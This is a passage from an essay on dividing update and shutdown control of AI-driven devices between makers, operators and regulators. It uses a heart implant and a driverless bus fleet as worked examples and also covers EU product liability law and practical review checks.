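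The company released its main software in stages, first to its own machines and then to early adopters, and customers could choose to stay one or two versions behind. But it sent rule files through a separate, faster channel that skipped those stages and that customers could not control. Customers that had stayed behind still received the faulty file if they ran version 7.11 or later. Machines crashed almost as soon as they used the new rule, so an hour's trial on a handful of computers would probably have caught the fault.

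CrowdStrike has since begun releasing its rule files to successive test groups, with a waiting period between them, and can now roll the files back. Customers can choose when and where the files arrive. The company had treated these files as data that needed less caution than code, and designers of AI systems could easily make the same mistake. A driverless car's behaviour depends on its model and on maps, speed limits and settings that the maker can change separately. Waymo used such a change to apply flood restrictions to its whole fleet in a day.

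A flood warning should not have to wait two months, but the fast channel still needs a short staged rollout, because a typing error in an urgent restriction could stop every car at once. A gateway that holds back software updates but lets settings through would not have protected CrowdStrike's customers, because the faulty update was a settings change.

### What divided control costs

The obvious drawback is delay. The parties can limit it by agreeing in advance on a shorter route for emergencies, with a trial of hours instead of weeks, and on who may declare an emergency. If only the maker can, it may declare emergencies too readily.

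Deadlock is harder to notice in advance. The operator may reject an update that the maker considers essential, or the maker may withhold its signature during a dispute over a bill. A useful rule is to require both parties' agreement to change the device but let either one restrict it, for example by switching off a dangerous function. This works only if the restricted state is safe, as with a pacemaker's tested fixed mode.

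The parties also need a rule for when one of them fails to decide. If a bus operator has not decided on a safety fix within, say, seven days, the affected function could switch off until the operator decides. With an implant, a missed decision should leave the patient's treatment unchanged. If the parties openly disagree, the regulator can order one of them to act.

The third drawback is unclear blame. After an accident, the maker can point out that the operator tested the update, and the operator can reply that the maker wrote it. The FDA describes cybersecurity as a responsibility that hospitals, patients, clinicians and manufacturers share. This is fair, but each party can easily leave a shared duty to the others. Each release should carry a record of who tested what, on how many devices, and who approved it. The maker can then answer for faults in the software, and the operator for the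 tests it promised to run.

### Who holds each power in two examples

The two examples are imaginary. One is an implanted defibrillator with an AI model that judges whether a fast heart rhythm needs a shock. The other is a city fleet of 300 electric buses, 100 from each of three makers, in which AI drives one maker's buses without a driver on board.

| Power | Heart implant | City bus fleet |
|---|---|---|
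| Issue an update | the maker signs, after the regulator's approval where the law requires it | the maker signs |
| Install it | the clinic, by wand, with staff present | the operator, through its gateway, in stages |
| Adjust or overrule | the clinician, within the maker's limits | the operator's control room sets routes and speeds |
| Stop | anyone at the bedside suspends shocks with a magnet; the clinic stops the device for good at the patient's request | a fire crew stops one bus by hand; the control room stops the fleet |
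| Refuse | the patient | the operator, but an unsafe bus may not carry passengers |

### A heart implant from start to finish

Suppose researchers find a weakness that would let someone nearby send the implant false commands. The maker tells the regulator and the clinics before it has a patch, so clinics can offer to switch off the implant's radio for patients who would rather lose remote monitoring than wait for the fix. When the patch is ready, the regulator publishes its estimate of the threat alongside the maker's failure rates, and each clinic contacts its patients.

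The clinic's time is the main constraint. A clinic that follows 600 of these patients and allows 20 minutes for each needs 200 hours of appointments. Fitting them into routine six-monthly visits adds about eight hours a week. Finishing in a month would take 50 hours a week, which many clinics could not staff, so they should begin with the patients most at risk. The maker should pay for the extra appointments. A clinic that waits for patients to ask could have uptake as low as Abbott's.

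Now suppose the update is faulty and the new model occasionally mistakes exercise for a dangerous rhythm. A clinic that sees an unexplained shock can suspend shocks for that patient under supervision and stop installing the update. The maker should halt the release everywhere after one credible report. Clinics then use a special authorisation signed by the maker to restore the earlier model for patients who already have the update.

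A staged release is less likely to catch a fault here than it is on buses. If the fault harms 1 patient in 3,000, about as often as Abbott's update caused complications, a first group of 100 patients has a 3% chance of revealing it. A 95% chance takes about 9,000 patients. So the maker has to do more testing before release. It can run the new model on heart rhythms that implants have already recorded, list every case in which the new model would have acted differently from the old one, and have cardiologists judge those cases. These checks would not reveal a problem with the installation itself, which is one reason to keep trained staff in the room.

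In an emergency, hospital staff can suspend the implant's shocks without needing anything from the maker, the home clinic or the patient. They hold a magnet over the implant, keep an external defibrillator ready, and remove the magnet afterwards. Each use of the magnet goes into the implant's record.

If the maker closes, either a regulator-approved successor takes over the signing credential or the maker's last update locks the firmware. In both cases, the clinic needs a programmer that works without the maker's servers, and the hospital should test that it does before buying the first implant.

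Some facts would justify a different arrangement. If an implant could store the new software while the old version kept running, then switch without pausing treatment, the case for a clinic visit would be much weaker. The patient could approve a security patch at home, and the clinic could check the result remotely. Changes to when the device gives a shock should still go through the clinic. A confirmed attack on a patient would greatly strengthen the recommendation to update, but the patient would still have the right to refuse. For a patient who lives many hours from a clinic, a visit from a mobile nurse with a device programmer may be better than a clinic visit or a home update.

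### A city bus fleet from start to finish

The AI in the driverless buses turns out to miss some cyclists when the sun is low. Without waiting for a fix, the operator's control room lowers the speed limit for those 100 buses the same day and takes them off roads with heavy cycle traffic around sunrise and sunset. If the operator hesitates, the regulator can order the restriction, and it can suspend the permit if the operator ignores the order.

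The maker signs a correction a week later. The operator installs it on five buses for two days, expands to 20 buses for three more days, and then installs it on all 100. The early stages give 70 bus-days, enough to catch a fault that appears daily but, as calculated above, not one that appears once in 200 bus-days. The operator therefore keeps the speed limit until the full fleet has run for another six days. The buses also need to encounter low sun and cyclists during those days, so a cloudy week may not count.

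If the update is faulty and the first five buses won't start the next morning, the city loses 5 of its 300 buses. If the operator had released it to all the driverless buses overnight, the city would have lost a third of its fleet. The other makers' buses run different software and would keep going in either case. The operator needs a way to reinstall the earlier version, and the purchase contract should require the maker to supply the necessary authorisation with every release, because the maker's office may be closed when the buses fail to start.

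In an emergency on the street, a fire crew uses a physical control on the outside of the bus that needs no password. If the bus loses its connection, it pulls over where it safely can. A criminal who got into the control room could stop buses but could not sign new software, so the worst outcome would be a stoppage. To make that harder, the operator could require a second member of staff to confirm any command that stops more than ten buses.

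The maker may exit because of a bankruptcy, a payment dispute or a political crisis. The operator then closes the gateway, and the buses keep running on the last software version it tested. But driverless buses would become less safe as roads changed, and the operator would have to put drivers on them, if they have a driver's seat, or retire them within months. Escrow would help, but the two other makers' buses are more dependable protection.

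A fleet with human drivers and no wireless updates hardly needs a gateway, because staff with a cable at the depot can do the same job. A small town may not have anyone to run a gateway. It could share one with its neighbours, but a mistake there would reach every town's buses, so each town should keep the right to hold back releases to its own buses. Driverless buses that rely on the maker's staff for remote help cannot be completely isolated, so the city should either require the operator to be able to run the service with its own staff or accept that the maker can end it.

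### Matching liability to authority

A party that can change a device should pay if the change hurts someone. Otherwise it has little reason to be careful. The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024), the new Product Liability Directive, moves closer to this principle. It lets people claim compensation for defective products, including software and therefore AI, without proving that anyone was negligent. It covers products that a company places on the market or puts into service from 9 December 2026. Devices sold earlier, including the implants that patients already have, stay under the 1985 directive.

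Under the usual rule, a manufacturer can escape liability by showing that the defect probably arose after it sold the product. The new directive removes that defence where the defect comes from software, an update or a missing safety update that was within the manufacturer's control. Being able to supply updates counts as control, so a manufacturer that keeps the signing credential and a way to reach the device also keeps liability. A company that has announced the end of support might argue that its control ended on that date, but the argument looks weak if it could still send an update the next day.

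This fits divided control reasonably well. If the maker issues a patch and the owner never installs it, the maker should not be liable for the missing update, according to the preamble in the version published by the Council of the European Union, because installation was beyond the maker's control. A court may also reduce compensation for an injured person who negligently failed to install an update. A patient who declined one on a cardiologist's advice was hardly negligent, so the clinic should record that advice. If the device already had the weakness when the maker sold it, offering a patch later does not by itself clear the maker of liability.

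In Europe, a maker's liability to the victim does not shrink because a criminal exploited a weakness in the product or a third party was careless. In the American Autopilot verdict, Tesla owed only its own share of the compensatory damages. If a European court found a car defective in a similar case, the victim's family could recover the full compensation from the maker, which could then pursue the driver under national law. A company cannot avoid this liability by contract. European makers will therefore have more reason than American ones to prevent foreseeable misuse by the person who can overrule the system.

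The directive also applies to some operators. A company that builds a product for its own use counts as a manufacturer, which would include a robotaxi firm that never sells a car. A business also counts as one if it substantially modifies a product outside the original maker's control and then supplies it or puts it into service. A bus operator that rewrote the driving software would therefore take on the maker's liability, but one that only delays or releases the maker's updates normally would not. The directive exempts volunteers who share free software outside any business, such as the patients who wrote their own insulin software.

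Clinics and regulators mostly fall outside these rules. A patient hurt by a botched installation would have to rely on national malpractice law, and someone hurt by a regulator's remote command would have to sue the state. This is another argument against giving a regulator a Key, because the regulator would have authority over every make of device without being liable for its mistakes under the main European law on defective products.

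The directive has gaps even where it applies. It does not oblige anyone to provide updates. It compensates people for injury, damage to private property and loss of private data, so a bus company cannot use it to recover lost fares when its vehicles stop working. The right to compensation generally ends ten years after the maker places the device on the market, or 25 years for injuries that are slow to emerge, and ordinary updates do not restart that period. A pacemaker with a ten-year battery that spent a year in a warehouse could outlast the patient's right to claim. If the maker is insolvent, governments may set up compensation schemes but do not have to. Hospitals and cities should therefore write their own contract terms on support periods and lost service, and check that the maker has insurance.

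Protection will also start at different times in different countries. EU governments have to write the directive into national law by 9 December. Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026), a law firm's survey from about four months before the deadline, found that only Hungary, Croatia and Lithuania had finished, and found no public movement in Greece, Luxembourg, Malta, Portugal or Spain. Germany's parliament passed its law in October (Nicolas, *Neues Produkthaftungsrecht*, 2026). Five days before the deadline, Austria's government had not yet put a bill before parliament (Januschewsky, *Neue Produkthaftung*, 2026). People generally cannot sue a private company under a directive alone, so an injured person's rights may depend for some time on where they live.

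### Checks that a reviewer can run

A written arrangement can look sound even if nobody has tried to use it. A hospital buyer, transport authority or regulator can test an arrangement without the source code.

**Time from patch to installation.** The FDA asks manufacturers to record the average installation time, but this figure can hide the devices that never got the patch. If 25 of 100 implants received a patch after 60 days on average and the other 75 never did, the average is still 60 days. The reviewer should ask what share of all devices had the patch after 30, 90 and 365 days, and whether the rest lacked it because it was refused, it was never offered, the device had no connection, or the device could not take it. A count of devices by software version is a useful cross-check because each old version in use may carry different risks.

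The reviewer asks the maker to list everything it can change after sale, including models, maps, thresholds and settings, and every route it can use to change them. The maker then sends a harmless change to a test unit by each route. If any change reaches the unit without the operator's approval, the operator does not control updates, even if the contract gives it that control.

The people who would have to stop the device should drill the stop procedure without warning, at an awkward hour and with the mobile network switched off. For an implant, they would be emergency staff who have never seen the model, working on a device connected to a heart simulator. For a bus, they would be a night-shift controller and a fire crew on a closed road. The reviewer sets the maximum time beforehand, checks that the device reaches its safe state, and then times the restart. Even after 20 successes in 20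 drills, the true failure rate could plausibly be as high as 14%, so drills should continue throughout the device's life.

**Removal of a former holder's access.** The reviewer picks a person or organization that should no longer have access, such as a technician who resigned, a replaced maintenance contractor or a patient's previous clinic. With permission, the team tries the old credential on a test unit. The dismissed employee at the Texas car dealership shows why this matters. A device that was offline when the company cancelled the credential may still accept it, so the team should include such a device in the test. Credentials that expire unless renewed reduce this problem, but emergency access must not depend on someone remembering to renew them.

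After the stop drill, the maker, the operator and the reviewer each reconstruct from the records who did what and when. If their accounts differ, or only the maker can open the file, the log will not settle a dispute. A tamper-evident log helps because each entry includes a fingerprint of the one before, so deleting or rewriting an entry breaks the chain. A copy held elsewhere prevents someone from replacing the whole file. Woods and colleagues wrote in 2019 that most medical devices had no activity logs, and that manufacturers might therefore be unaware of harm from malfunctions. The FDA also advises that security controls should not be intended to keep users from their own device data.

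A manufacturer can now lose a lawsuit in Europe because of poor records. Under the new directive, a court must presume that a product is defective if the manufacturer fails to disclose relevant evidence when legally required to, or if the product lacks the logging required by safety law. The manufacturer can try to rebut the presumption. An operator usually does not face this presumption, but it will want to be able to prove when it received and released a patch.
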